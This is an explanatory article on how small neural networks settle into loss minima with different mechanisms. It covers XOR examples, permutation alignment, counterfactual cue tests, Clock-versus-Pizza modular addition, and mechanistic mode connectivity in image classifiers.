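# Different mechanisms in separate loss minima: how small neural networks settle on one, and how to move them to a better one

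## Two networks with the same answers and different mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the correct ones. The *training loss* measures how far off the outputs still are. A low training loss means that the outputs on those examples are close to correct, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. One image classifier may recognise an object by its shape while another, with the same score on the same photographs, uses the scenery behind it. A network's *mechanism* is the way it gets from input to answer. In practice, researchers identify it by finding which attributes of the input the answers depend on.

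A common way to study such pairs is to treat every possible setting of the weights as a point in space and the loss at that setting as a height. Trained networks then sit in the low places of a landscape. The main questions are whether networks with different mechanisms sit in different low places, what lies between those places, and whether further training can move a network from one to another. The answers matter in practice because one of the two mechanisms often fails on new inputs. Modern networks have millions of weights or more, so their landscapes are hard to picture, but a network with eight weights can show most of the ideas, and its arithmetic fits on a page.

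### Two solutions to XOR

The task is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The four training examples are the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), with targets 0, 1, 1 and 0. The loss is the mean squared error, the average over the four points of the squared difference between output and target.

A purely linear function of the two inputs does badly here. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) works the case through in its chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*: the best linear model outputs one half everywhere, for a loss of 0.25. To do better, a network needs *hidden units* between input and output. Each hidden unit here multiplies the two inputs by weights of its own, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result on if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last step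 is the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of what the hidden units pass on, with no constant added. Two hidden units are enough, and here are two ways to use them:

A(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

B(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B is the textbook's solution. On (0,0), both its units give 0. On (1,0) and (0,1), the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. On (1,1), the first gives 2 and the second gives 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. Network A is simpler because at most one of its units is active at a time and their sum is the distance between the inputs, |x1 − x2|. That distance is 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 on the other two points. Both networks have a loss of exactly zero.

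The point (0.5, 0.5) was not among the examples. A outputs 0 there because the inputs are equal, while B outputs relu(1) − 2·relu(0) = 1. This is their largest disagreement in the square whose corners are the training points. In that square, B's output exceeds A's by 1 − max(|2·x1 − 1|, |2·x2 − 1|), which is zero along all four edges and positive everywhere inside. So we could add any number of training points along the edges, labelled with the output that A and B share there, and still have no evidence for one network over the other.

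The two functions differ because A depends only on the difference between x1 and x2, while B depends only on their sum. Adding 0.2 to both inputs therefore never changes A's output, and moving 0.2 from one input to the other never changes B's. On the training points, either the difference or the sum is enough to determine the answer.

Ordinary training can produce either mechanism, depending on the starting weights. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, varying only the random starting weights. Their set-up differed slightly from the one above, with inputs of −1 and 1, a bias on the output, and cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification. Of the 1,000 networks, 296 reached a loss below one trillionth, and these fell into six types. Three types,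 totalling 140 networks, depend only on the difference of the inputs, and the other three, totalling 156, depend only on the sum. Up to scale and the output bias, 83 of the networks have the form of A and 34 the form of B. Theiss and colleagues caution that a different training method might produce other types or other proportions.

The split doesn't depend on ReLU either. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, used smooth sigmoid units in a two-unit XOR network and listed five quite different weight settings that solve the task. In the first, each hidden unit gives the two inputs nearly equal weights, as in B. In the second, each hidden unit gives them weights of opposite sign, as in A.

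### The straight line between them

Each hidden unit has four numbers attached to it: a weight for x1, a weight for x2, a bias, and the outgoing weight by which the output multiplies it. The two networks are therefore two points in an eight-dimensional space:

A: (1, −1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 1)

B: (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −2)

Both points are *minima*, settings of the weights at which training loss is as low as training gets it. (In larger networks the loss rarely reaches exactly zero, and researchers count any setting below some small threshold.) To see what lies between the two, take the average of each number. The midpoint network has units (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −0.5, −0.5), which is to say that it computes

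relu(x1) − 0.5·relu(x2 − 0.5).

The network halfway between the two perfect networks is correct on (0,0) and (1,0), but it outputs −0.25 on (0,1), where the target is 1, and 0.75 on (1,1), where the target is 0. The squared errors are 0, 0, 1.5625 and 0.5625. Their mean is 0.531, higher than the 0.25 from always answering one half.

The networks on the straight line between A and B have weights (1 − t)·A + t·B, with t running from 0 to 1 and the midpoint at t = 0.5. For this pair, the loss rises steadily from 0 at A to 0.244 at t = 0.25 and peaks at 0.531 at the midpoint. It then falls symmetrically back to 0 at B.

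The height of that peak is the *loss barrier*, defined as the highest loss on the path between two networks minus the average loss of the two ends. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) and *BUMP* (2026) use this definition for straight lines. Some papers, including *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), instead subtract an average of the two end losses weighted by the position of each point on the line, then take the largest difference. The two definitions give the same barrier when the ends have equal loss, as they do here.

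Two networks are *linearly connected* when the straight line between them has no barrier or, in experiments, a barrier close to zero. A *basin* is a region of low loss around a minimum. Two minima count as in separate basins when the straight line between them crosses a barrier, as it does for A and B.

### The same network written differently

One objection to the midpoint calculation is that it paired the first unit of A with the first unit of B, although the order of the units is arbitrary. If we swap two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function but sits at a different point in weight space.

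The objection is serious because the order of the units alone can create a barrier. Averaging A with a copy of A whose two units are swapped pairs (1, −1, 0, 1) with (−1, 1, 0, 1). The input weights cancel, so the midpoint outputs 0 for every input and has a loss of 0.5, even though A and the copy compute the same function. Swapping the units back removes the barrier.

The remedy is *permutation alignment*: before comparing weights, reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's. With two hidden units there are only two orders to try. Putting B's second unit first and averaging again gives the midpoint

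relu(x2) − 0.5·relu(x1 − 0.5),

which is the earlier midpoint with the roles of x1 and x2 exchanged. The errors move from (0,1) to (1,0) and the loss stays at 0.531.

| Input | Target | A | B | Midpoint | Midpoint, B's units swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error | | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
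| (0.5, 0.5), not in training | none | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So the order of the hidden units does not explain the barrier between A and B. Nobody can try every order in a network of ordinary size. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 orders for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, so alignment has to rely on algorithms that search for a good match.

Rescaling a ReLU unit, like reordering, leaves the network's function unchanged. If you multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number, the two changes cancel. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these and other symmetries.

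Rescaling, like reordering, can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of both units of A by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10. The resulting network, A′, computes the same function as A. But the midpoint between A and A′ has incoming weights of size 5.5 and outgoing weights of 0.55, so it outputs 5.5 × 0.55 = 3.025 on the two points where it should output 1. The barrier is 2.05, almost four times the one between A and B. It grows without limit as the scaling factor increases, in line with a result in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), which proves that the barrier on the straight line can be arbitrarily large for a class of networks whose units allow rescaling. The barrier of 0.531 between A and B therefore depends on the scale of the weights given above, and a barrier is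 informative about mechanisms only when we have some reason to think that it doesn't come from how the weights are written.

We cannot infer that two networks use different input attributes just because a barrier remains between them after reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand two small networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, to recognise points with x1 below zero and x2 above zero. One tests x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, and the other does the reverse. None of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier between them, yet multiplying out the weights shows that they have exactly the same output at every point of the square on which the task is set. The example is artificial, and they present it as one that normal training would probably not produce. For A and B, we know that the input attributes differ because we looked at the two networks' outputs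 on a fifth point.

### From XOR to photographs

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, describe the same problem in image classifiers. They note that in most collections of photographs, the background is correlated with the object because of how people gathered the pictures. Suppose every boat in one collection is on water and every car is on a road. Shape and background are then both *cues*, attributes of the input that predict the label. A classifier can reach zero training loss by using either one, much as A uses the difference and B uses the sum.

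The training loss cannot favour shape over background in such a collection, since both give the right label on every photograph. Testing on more photographs from the same collection will not distinguish them either, because the correlation holds there too. The problem appears when the classifier is used on a photograph of, say, a boat on a trailer. This is a *conflict input*, on which the two cues point to different labels, and it has the same role as (0.5, 0.5) in the XOR example. The classifier that uses shape still outputs "boat", but the one that uses background outputs "car", and will do so for every boat on a road, however well it scored in training. Background is a *spurious cue*, or shortcut, here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where the network will be used.

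Image classification differs from the XOR example in two ways. The XOR task doesn't define a correct output at (0.5, 0.5), so neither A nor B is the better network. With images, one mechanism is usually better because it does what people want, such as classifying a boat on a trailer as a boat, even though the training data doesn't specify this. Real correlations are also rarely perfect. If the training set included a few boats on land, a classifier that used only the background would make some errors, so training would favor using shape as well, though perhaps only weakly.

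### A blocked line and a missing path

The calculation shows a barrier only along the straight line between A and B. Infinitely many other paths join them in the eight-dimensional space, so the two solutions may not be cut off from each other.

A and A′ are not linearly connected, because the straight line between them crosses a barrier of 2.05. But a curved path with no barrier joins them. We can follow it by gradually increasing the scaling factor from 1 to 10, always dividing the outgoing weights by the current factor. At every point on this curve, the network computes exactly |x1 − x2|, so the loss stays at zero.

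Two networks are *disconnected* only when no low-loss path, straight or curved, joins them. This is a much stronger condition than having a loss barrier on the straight line between them, and much harder to establish, because a single low-loss path refutes it. The terms used in the literature tend to blur the two conditions. "Separate basins" and "linearly disconnected" normally refer only to the straight line, and the "single basin" that Ainsworth and colleagues argue for is also a claim about straight lines, after reordering.

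Lubana and colleagues state that, given enough spare weights, a continuous low-loss path always exists between two minima, even if their mechanisms have nothing in common. In experiments with image classifiers that relied on different cues, they found simple curved low-loss paths between networks where the loss rose along the straight line, even after reordering the units. Networks A and B have no spare weights, so whether any low-loss path joins them depends on what two hidden units can compute along it.

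## How to tell which mechanism a trained classifier uses

With the XOR networks A and B, a fifth point outside the training set was enough to show that their outputs depend on different things. An image classifier has too many weights to read, but you can test it in much the same way by changing one cue in an image, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the network's predictions change. The procedure has four steps.

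1. List the cues that the network might use, such as shape, colour, texture or background.
2. For each cue, build a *counterfactual test set*: test images with that one attribute removed or randomised and the rest kept.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on each of these sets and on the unedited test images.
4. Compare the results. If accuracy falls when a cue changes, the network depends on that cue. If accuracy stays where it was, the network ignores the cue, or can at least do without it.

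### What counts as the same mechanism

Lubana and colleagues turn the fourth step into a definition. They treat each image as the product of a list of independent variables, such as the shape of the object and the background behind it. An *intervention* sets one of those variables to a new value and regenerates the image with the others unchanged. A network is *invariant* to the intervention if changing that attribute doesn't raise its loss:

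loss on the original images = average loss on the same images with the attribute set to each of its possible values

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same interventions. In the example of boats on water and cars on roads, swapping the background changes the predictions of a classifier that uses background, but not those of one that uses shape. Swapping the object changes only the shape classifier's predictions, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

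The definition depends on a list of interventions, so two networks can count as similar merely because the list omits the attribute on which they differ. The definition also requires exact equality, but measured accuracy varies by a point or two for reasons unrelated to mechanism, so researchers have to decide how large a drop matters.

When several cues agree in the data, it helps to randomise them in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose three cues all predict the label and a network takes a majority vote among them. Randomising any one cue leaves the other two in agreement, so accuracy doesn't change and the network appears to ignore all three. Randomising two at once lowers accuracy, because those two can then outvote the third. Lubana and colleagues also state that a network invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together, which would make one test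 set per cue enough, but they assume that the attributes vary independently, and shortcuts arise when attributes don't.

### Datasets with a planted cue

Changing the background of a real photograph and nothing else is hard. Lubana and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a cue of their own to existing images, which they could then move or delete at will. They made the cue easy to compute so that networks would readily learn to use it. Their three datasets are:

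- CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a box of 3×3 pixels whose position depends on the class.
- CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, with a 3×3 box whose colour gives the first digit of the class number and whose position gives the second. A network needs both to work out the class from the box.
- Dominoes, in which each CIFAR-10 photograph is joined to a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing images. Each photograph class always goes with the same clothing class, so the clothing is the planted cue.

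They then ran each network on four versions of the test set. "Cue kept" leaves the image as it is, and "cue removed" deletes the box. "Cue randomised" moves the box to a random position, so it no longer predicts the label. "Image randomised" keeps the box but replaces the photograph underneath with another, such as a cat with a plane. In that version, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates.

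The table shows how to read the results for CIFAR-10. The two middle columns give the results expected from a network that used only the box, and from one that used only the photograph and recognised 75% of photographs. The expected values of 10 come from guessing among ten equally common classes. The last two columns give Lubana and colleagues' measurements for two sets of networks, averaged over three training runs. Both sets were first trained on data in which 60% of the images had the box, then on 2,500 images without it. For this second stage, one set had ordinary fine-tuning and the other had a method designed to remove the reliance on the box.

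| Test set | Box only (expected) | Photograph only (expected) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Method aimed at the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | 100 | 75 | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Cue removed | 10 | 75 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Cue randomised | 10 | 75 | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Image randomised | 100 | 10 | 83.4 | 8.75 |

The two sets of networks are about equally accurate on images without boxes, with ordinary fine-tuning slightly ahead, but their accuracies differ by 50 points when the box is randomised. Testing only on images without boxes would miss this difference. The networks in the last column are close to invariant to the box, since their accuracy hardly changes with the box and drops to about the level of guessing when the photograph changes.

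The ordinarily fine-tuned networks don't fit either expected column. They classify three quarters of the photographs correctly when there is no box, so they can recognise photographs. But when there is a box, they mostly follow it, even if the photograph shows something else. Finding both behaviours took two test sets, one with the cue removed to check whether the networks can do without it, and one with the cue randomised to check whether they still prefer it.

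### Conflict inputs and accuracy per cue

Putting the box in the wrong place creates a conflict input, one whose cues indicate different labels. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) rely on such inputs in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They train each network only on images whose cues all agree, then test it on every combination of cue values. They score the network once for each cue, treating that cue as the correct label.

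Here is a small version with three classes and two cues. In training, class 1 is always a red circle, class 2 a green triangle and class 3 a blue square. The test set has all nine combinations of colour and shape. A network that follows colour answers like this:

| | Circle (1) | Triangle (2) | Square (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

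All nine answers are correct when scored by colour, but only the three on the diagonal are correct when scored by shape, so the accuracy on shape is 1/3. With any number of cues that each take L values, a network that follows colour gets 1/L on every other cue, because each value of that cue appears equally often among the test images of one colour. Adding size as a third cue gives 27 combinations, and the network then scores 27/27 on colour, 9/27 on shape and 9/27 on size.

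The 1/L comes from the diagonal, where the cues agree. On the six conflict inputs alone, the colour-following network scores 6/6 on colour and 0/6 on shape. No network could do well on both, because it gives each input only one answer, and the right answer for a blue triangle is 3 by colour but 2 by shape. Over the full grid, an answer can match both cues only on the diagonal, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1 + 1/L, or 4/3 in this example.

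That limit is a useful check on the box experiment. Randomising the box and randomising the photograph both produce random pairings of photograph and box classes. One test scores the answers by photograph and the other by box. If the random draws are even across the ten classes, the two accuracies can sum to at most 110%. For the ordinarily fine-tuned networks they sum to 107.0%, so at least 97% of the answers matched the photograph or the box.

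A score of 1/L on a cue shows only that the network doesn't follow that cue. A network that always answered "1" would also score 1/3 on both colour and shape.

Scimeca and colleagues applied the design to DSprites, a set of images of simple shapes on a black background, in every combination of shape, scale, orientation and position. They added colour to the images. With three classes, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers) both scored near 100% on colour and 33.3% on each of the other cues, the scores expected of a network that follows colour alone. The results varied little across ten training runs from different starting weights.

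They also used UTKFace, about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. The collection already contains faces with the conflicting combinations, so they didn't have to edit any images, which is an advantage of the design wherever such images exist.

### How the tests mislead

The list of cues being tested may be incomplete. On UTKFace, the networks classified new faces perfectly when age, gender and ethnicity agreed, but their accuracy for each cue was too low to explain this. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks used another cue that nobody had labelled.

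That may be right, but a mixture of the listed cues could produce a similar pattern. With two classes, a network that took a majority vote among age, gender and ethnicity would be right whenever all three agreed, but would score only 75% on each separately. Comparing faces with the same listed age group, gender and ethnicity can help tell the two explanations apart. If the network's answers still vary consistently among these faces, something outside the list is probably affecting the answers.

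A listed cue can also contain an unlisted one. Each CIFAR-10 photograph includes an object and a background, and the "image randomised" condition replaces both. The last column of the box table therefore shows that those networks use the photograph, but not whether they use the object's shape or the background.

Partial reliance is common and harder to interpret. In the DSprites experiment, a 20-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, favoured colour less strongly than the other two networks and also picked up scale, shape and orientation. On Dominoes, Lubana and colleagues tested ordinarily fine-tuned networks, again with the cue in 60% of the original training images. These networks matched the photograph 43.8% of the time when the clothing was random, and matched the clothing 56.1% of the time when the photograph was random. These averages don't show whether the networks weigh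 both cues on every image or follow the clothing on some images and the photograph on others, so finding out requires looking at the answers image by image.

Removing a cue and setting it against another cue can also lead to different conclusions about the same kind of network. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more often chose the texture's category, while people more often chose the shape's. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises such images for forcing a choice between the two cues. It instead suppresses texture, shape and colour one at a time, measures the remaining accuracy, and concludes that the networks have no inherent bias towards texture and depend heavily on local shape.

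The two findings don't have to contradict each other. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a conflict test measures which cue dominates when cues disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The result can also change with how recognisable each cue is and which labels the scoring allows, and a cue that doesn't dominate may still be present in the network's intermediate layers. The better test depends on the failure you are worried about. You need conflict inputs if the classifier might be given images of boats on roads, but removing the background is closer to the real situation if the images might show boats in fog that hides it.

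Another problem is that edited images may be unlike anything in the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that networks behave very unpredictably on such images. A change in the answer may then reflect only the strangeness of the edit, not the cues the network normally uses. In the box experiment, for example, if every training image had a box, an image without one would be unfamiliar, and a drop in accuracy would be ambiguous. Moving the box to a position it often occupies in other training images keeps each part of the picture familiar, although the combination is new.

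An edit can also change more than intended. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an existing method for making young faces look old that also put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age go together among the men in the data. If a classifier's answer changed on one of those faces, either age or the patch could be responsible. Before trusting the accuracy figures, it helps to look through a sample of the edited images and to test the images on a network known to ignore the cue. Lubana and colleagues found that networks trained without boxes kept the same accuracy when boxes were added at random, so the boxes did not by themselves make the images harder to classify.

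### The same answers by different internal steps

Even with a complete list of cues and perfect edits, these tests show only which attributes of the input matter. Two networks may depend on the same attributes and still compute the answer differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using small networks trained on modular addition. The networks added two numbers a and b from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping around at 59 as hours do at 12 on a clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock.

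There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and the networks being compared had perfect accuracy on the pairs held out from training. Changing a or b just gives another addition problem, which the networks also get right. So a counterfactual test based only on the answers can't distinguish these networks.

Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that both place each number t on a circle at the angle w·t, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles of a and b and finds the number at the resulting angle, so the network must multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the line, which requires only absolute values.

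The midpoint is of little use for finding the sum when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Each network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. For a single circle, the two algorithms predict these scores:

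Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues based their first measure, *distance irrelevance*, on this. It is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference explains almost all the variation in the score, as in Pizza, and a value near 1 means it explains almost none.

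The other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the score responds to small changes in the internal representations of a and b. Pizza averages the two, which treats them alike, so its symmetricity should be close to 1. Clock's should be lower because it multiplies them, which makes the effect of each input depend on the other.

"The Clock and the Pizza" began with two small transformers, one with normal attention, which sets how much weight each input gets, and one with attention fixed at a constant. The network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, which points to Pizza. The network with normal attention had values of 0.33 and 0.85, which points to Clock.

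Cutting the networks down to fewer circles supported this. With three circles, the normal network still got every sum right, while the constant-attention network got 91.4%. With one circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores on each of that network's three main circles, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

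Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, varying the strength of attention from constant to fully learned, the width from 32 to 512, and the number of layers from one to four. In one-layer networks, weak attention led to Pizza and strong attention to Clock. The transition was fairly sharp and came at stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to combine the two, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Many fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and in deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues mostly left for later work.

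### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

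Since 59 is prime, it can't be factored this way, but the networks do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and several circles together leave only one number. McCracken and colleagues found this structure in ordinary feed-forward networks and in transformers with either kind of attention, at depths from one to four layers. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that use the same search method with different data structures. On this view, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured can be real, but they are differences in how the networks implement the same method.

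Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type, and looked at the values reaching the first layer of hidden units after attention. If the supposed Clock network had already added the angles by then, these values should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make. In hundreds of newly trained networks, constant and learned attention gave nearly the same result.

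Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own data still show a difference between networks with constant and learned attention. When they recomputed the two older measures, the values for the two groups overlapped, and neither measure always identified the type of network. But gradient symmetricity separated the groups fairly well, and the difference was very strong in their statistical comparison. They also found that some hidden units in the networks with learned attention respond directly to a + b, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplying that Clock requires. There is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a general method, but the claim that they are the same in every respect is too strong.

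Researchers haven't agreed on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits the 2025 work with unifying all known addition algorithms, while *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach.

Part of the disagreement is about how much detail should count. Sun and Toneva argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that "the same algorithm" has no useful meaning until you choose a level of description. Their test doesn't require anyone to name the algorithm. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of another network. If not, they treat the two networks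 as using the same algorithm.

Six transformers, built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, were used to check the test. Four sort the list, each in a different way, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each had a hundred variants, and all the networks were more than 96% accurate. Pairs of networks were scored on a scale where 1 means they are indistinguishable under the test. Pairs that sort in different ways averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one sorts and the other counts averaged 0.01. Networks that sort in different ways therefore count as partly alike, and whether to call that one mechanism or two depends on the purpose.

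The coarser description is usually enough to find shortcuts. One classifier might recognise a road by its colour and another by its texture, but both would label a photograph of a boat being towed along a road as "car".

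## How to test whether two trained networks lie in separate basins

Counterfactual test sets can show that one classifier relies on the box and another on the photograph, but not where the two networks lie in weight space. To test that, you evaluate networks along paths between them. You first measure the loss along the straight line between the two, then repeat the measurement after aligning their hidden units, and then search for a curved path. Along each path, you also measure accuracy on the counterfactual test sets, because the loss alone can't show where the mechanism changes.

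### The straight line, before and after alignment

Researchers compute the loss at several values of t, from 0 at one network to 1 at the other. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues used eleven evenly spaced points and a random sample of 512 examples. So few points could miss a narrow barrier, though the peak is usually broad and near the middle.

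It helps to plot accuracy as well as loss, on both training and test data. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, warn that the test loss can look flat along the line between two networks merely because the networks have overfitted. They also found cases where the loss barrier was fairly small, between 0.1 and 1, but accuracy fell by up to 15%.

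If there is a barrier, the next step is to align the hidden units and interpolate again. Lubana and colleagues used a greedy method from *Git Re-Basin*. You run both networks on the same images and record each hidden unit's output. Starting with the first layer, you pair the units whose outputs are most alike and reorder one network to match the other, then repeat this for each later layer. Lubana and colleagues matched the units on images without boxes, and using images with boxes made no noticeable difference in a few trials.

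### A curved path

The simplest curve between two networks with weights θ1 and θ2 has one extra set of weights, θ12, which pulls the path away from the straight line:

(1 − t)²·θ1 + 2t(1 − t)·θ12 + t²·θ2

To find θ12, you pick a random t, compute the network's loss at that point on the curve, and adjust θ12 to lower that loss. You repeat this many times, keeping the two ends of the curve fixed.

This works well for the networks A and A′ from the XOR example. A′ is A rescaled by a factor of 10, and the straight line between them crosses a barrier of 2.05. If θ12 has the incoming weights of A and the outgoing weights of A′, then at t = 0.5 the incoming weights have size 3.25 and the outgoing weights 0.325, so the network outputs 3.25 × 0.325 = 1.056 on the two points where the target is 1. The worst networks on the curve, near t = 0.13 and t = 0.87, output 0.9 on those points. Their loss is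 0.005, about 1/400 of the barrier on the straight line, and training θ12 would lower it a little further.

A single bend isn't always enough. Another approach is to place a chain of points between the two networks and train each one until its loss is low, while keeping neighbouring points close together. You also have to check the loss along the straight segments between neighbours, because it could rise there even if it is low at every point in the chain.

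### What each result shows

The last step is to run every network along the path on the counterfactual test sets. Every network on the curve from A to A′ uses the same mechanism: it depends only on the difference between the two inputs, so the output at (0.5, 0.5) stays at 0. Lubana and colleagues call two networks *mechanistically connected* along a path when the loss stays low on the ordinary data and all the counterfactual sets.

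| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier on the straight line | The networks share a basin | Whether they use the same mechanism |
| Barrier before alignment, none after | The order of the hidden units caused the barrier | Whether they use the same mechanism |
| Barrier remains after alignment | The alignment that the algorithm found doesn't remove it | Whether another alignment would, and whether the mechanisms differ |
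| Low-loss curve found | The networks are not disconnected | Whether training would ever follow the curve |
| No low-loss curve found | This search failed | Whether another search would succeed |
| Counterfactual accuracy changes along the path | Reliance on that cue changes | How the computation inside the network changes |
| Counterfactual accuracy stays level | Reliance on the tested cues stays the same | Cues that nobody tested |

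A curve with one bend may fail where a longer chain would succeed, so a failed search can't show that two networks are disconnected.

### Networks trained with and without the box

Lubana and colleagues applied this procedure to two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-13. In each pair, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the box and the other without it, both for 100 passes through the data. The network trained without boxes ignores them, so both networks are good solutions for the images with boxes, but only one depends on the box.

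They compared four paths between the two networks: the straight line, the straight line after alignment, and two quadratic curves, one fitted on images with boxes and the other on images without. Both straight lines crossed a barrier, but curves along which the networks stayed accurate were easy to find. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and Dominoes.

None of the paths kept the mechanism constant. A curve fitted on one kind of image held its accuracy on that kind, but accuracy varied along the curve when the box or the photograph was random. The two ends respond differently to a misplaced box, so the response has to change somewhere along any path between them. The more useful finding is that the response can change without the ordinary loss rising, so someone who watched only the training loss would miss the change.

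A barrier between networks with different mechanisms may not be caused by the mechanisms, because the two networks in each pair also learned from different images. The natural control is a pair of networks that both ignore the box, trained from different starting weights and aligned in the same way. If the straight line between them crosses a similar barrier, the barrier in the main experiment is little evidence that the networks' different use of the box separates them.

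### The conjecture and its converse

Based on these and other experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if their minima of the loss on a dataset cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture such as reordering neurons.

The conjecture is about networks that ordinary training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand a pair of networks that have identical outputs but a barrier between them under every reordering. This pair would be a counterexample if the conjecture allowed any weights and treated reordering as the only symmetry. Lubana and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only solutions that gradient-based training reaches. They also argue that rescaling matters little in practice, because training tends to balance the size of the weights across layers.

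Some of the best evidence comes from a small synthetic task with the kind of control that the image experiment needs. Each input had 128 numbers, and two of them predicted the class. For one, a single threshold separated the two classes. For the other, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four thresholds. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and got these results:

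- Two networks that both used the simple attribute were linearly connected without any reordering.
- Two networks that both used the banded attribute were linearly connected after reordering.
- A network that used the simple attribute and one that used the banded attribute had a barrier between them even after reordering.

The first two results support the conjecture, since the pairs with the same mechanism were linearly connected. Fine-tuning experiments, in which a trained network is trained further on new data, also support it. Where a barrier appeared between the networks before and after fine-tuning, the two responded differently to the box.

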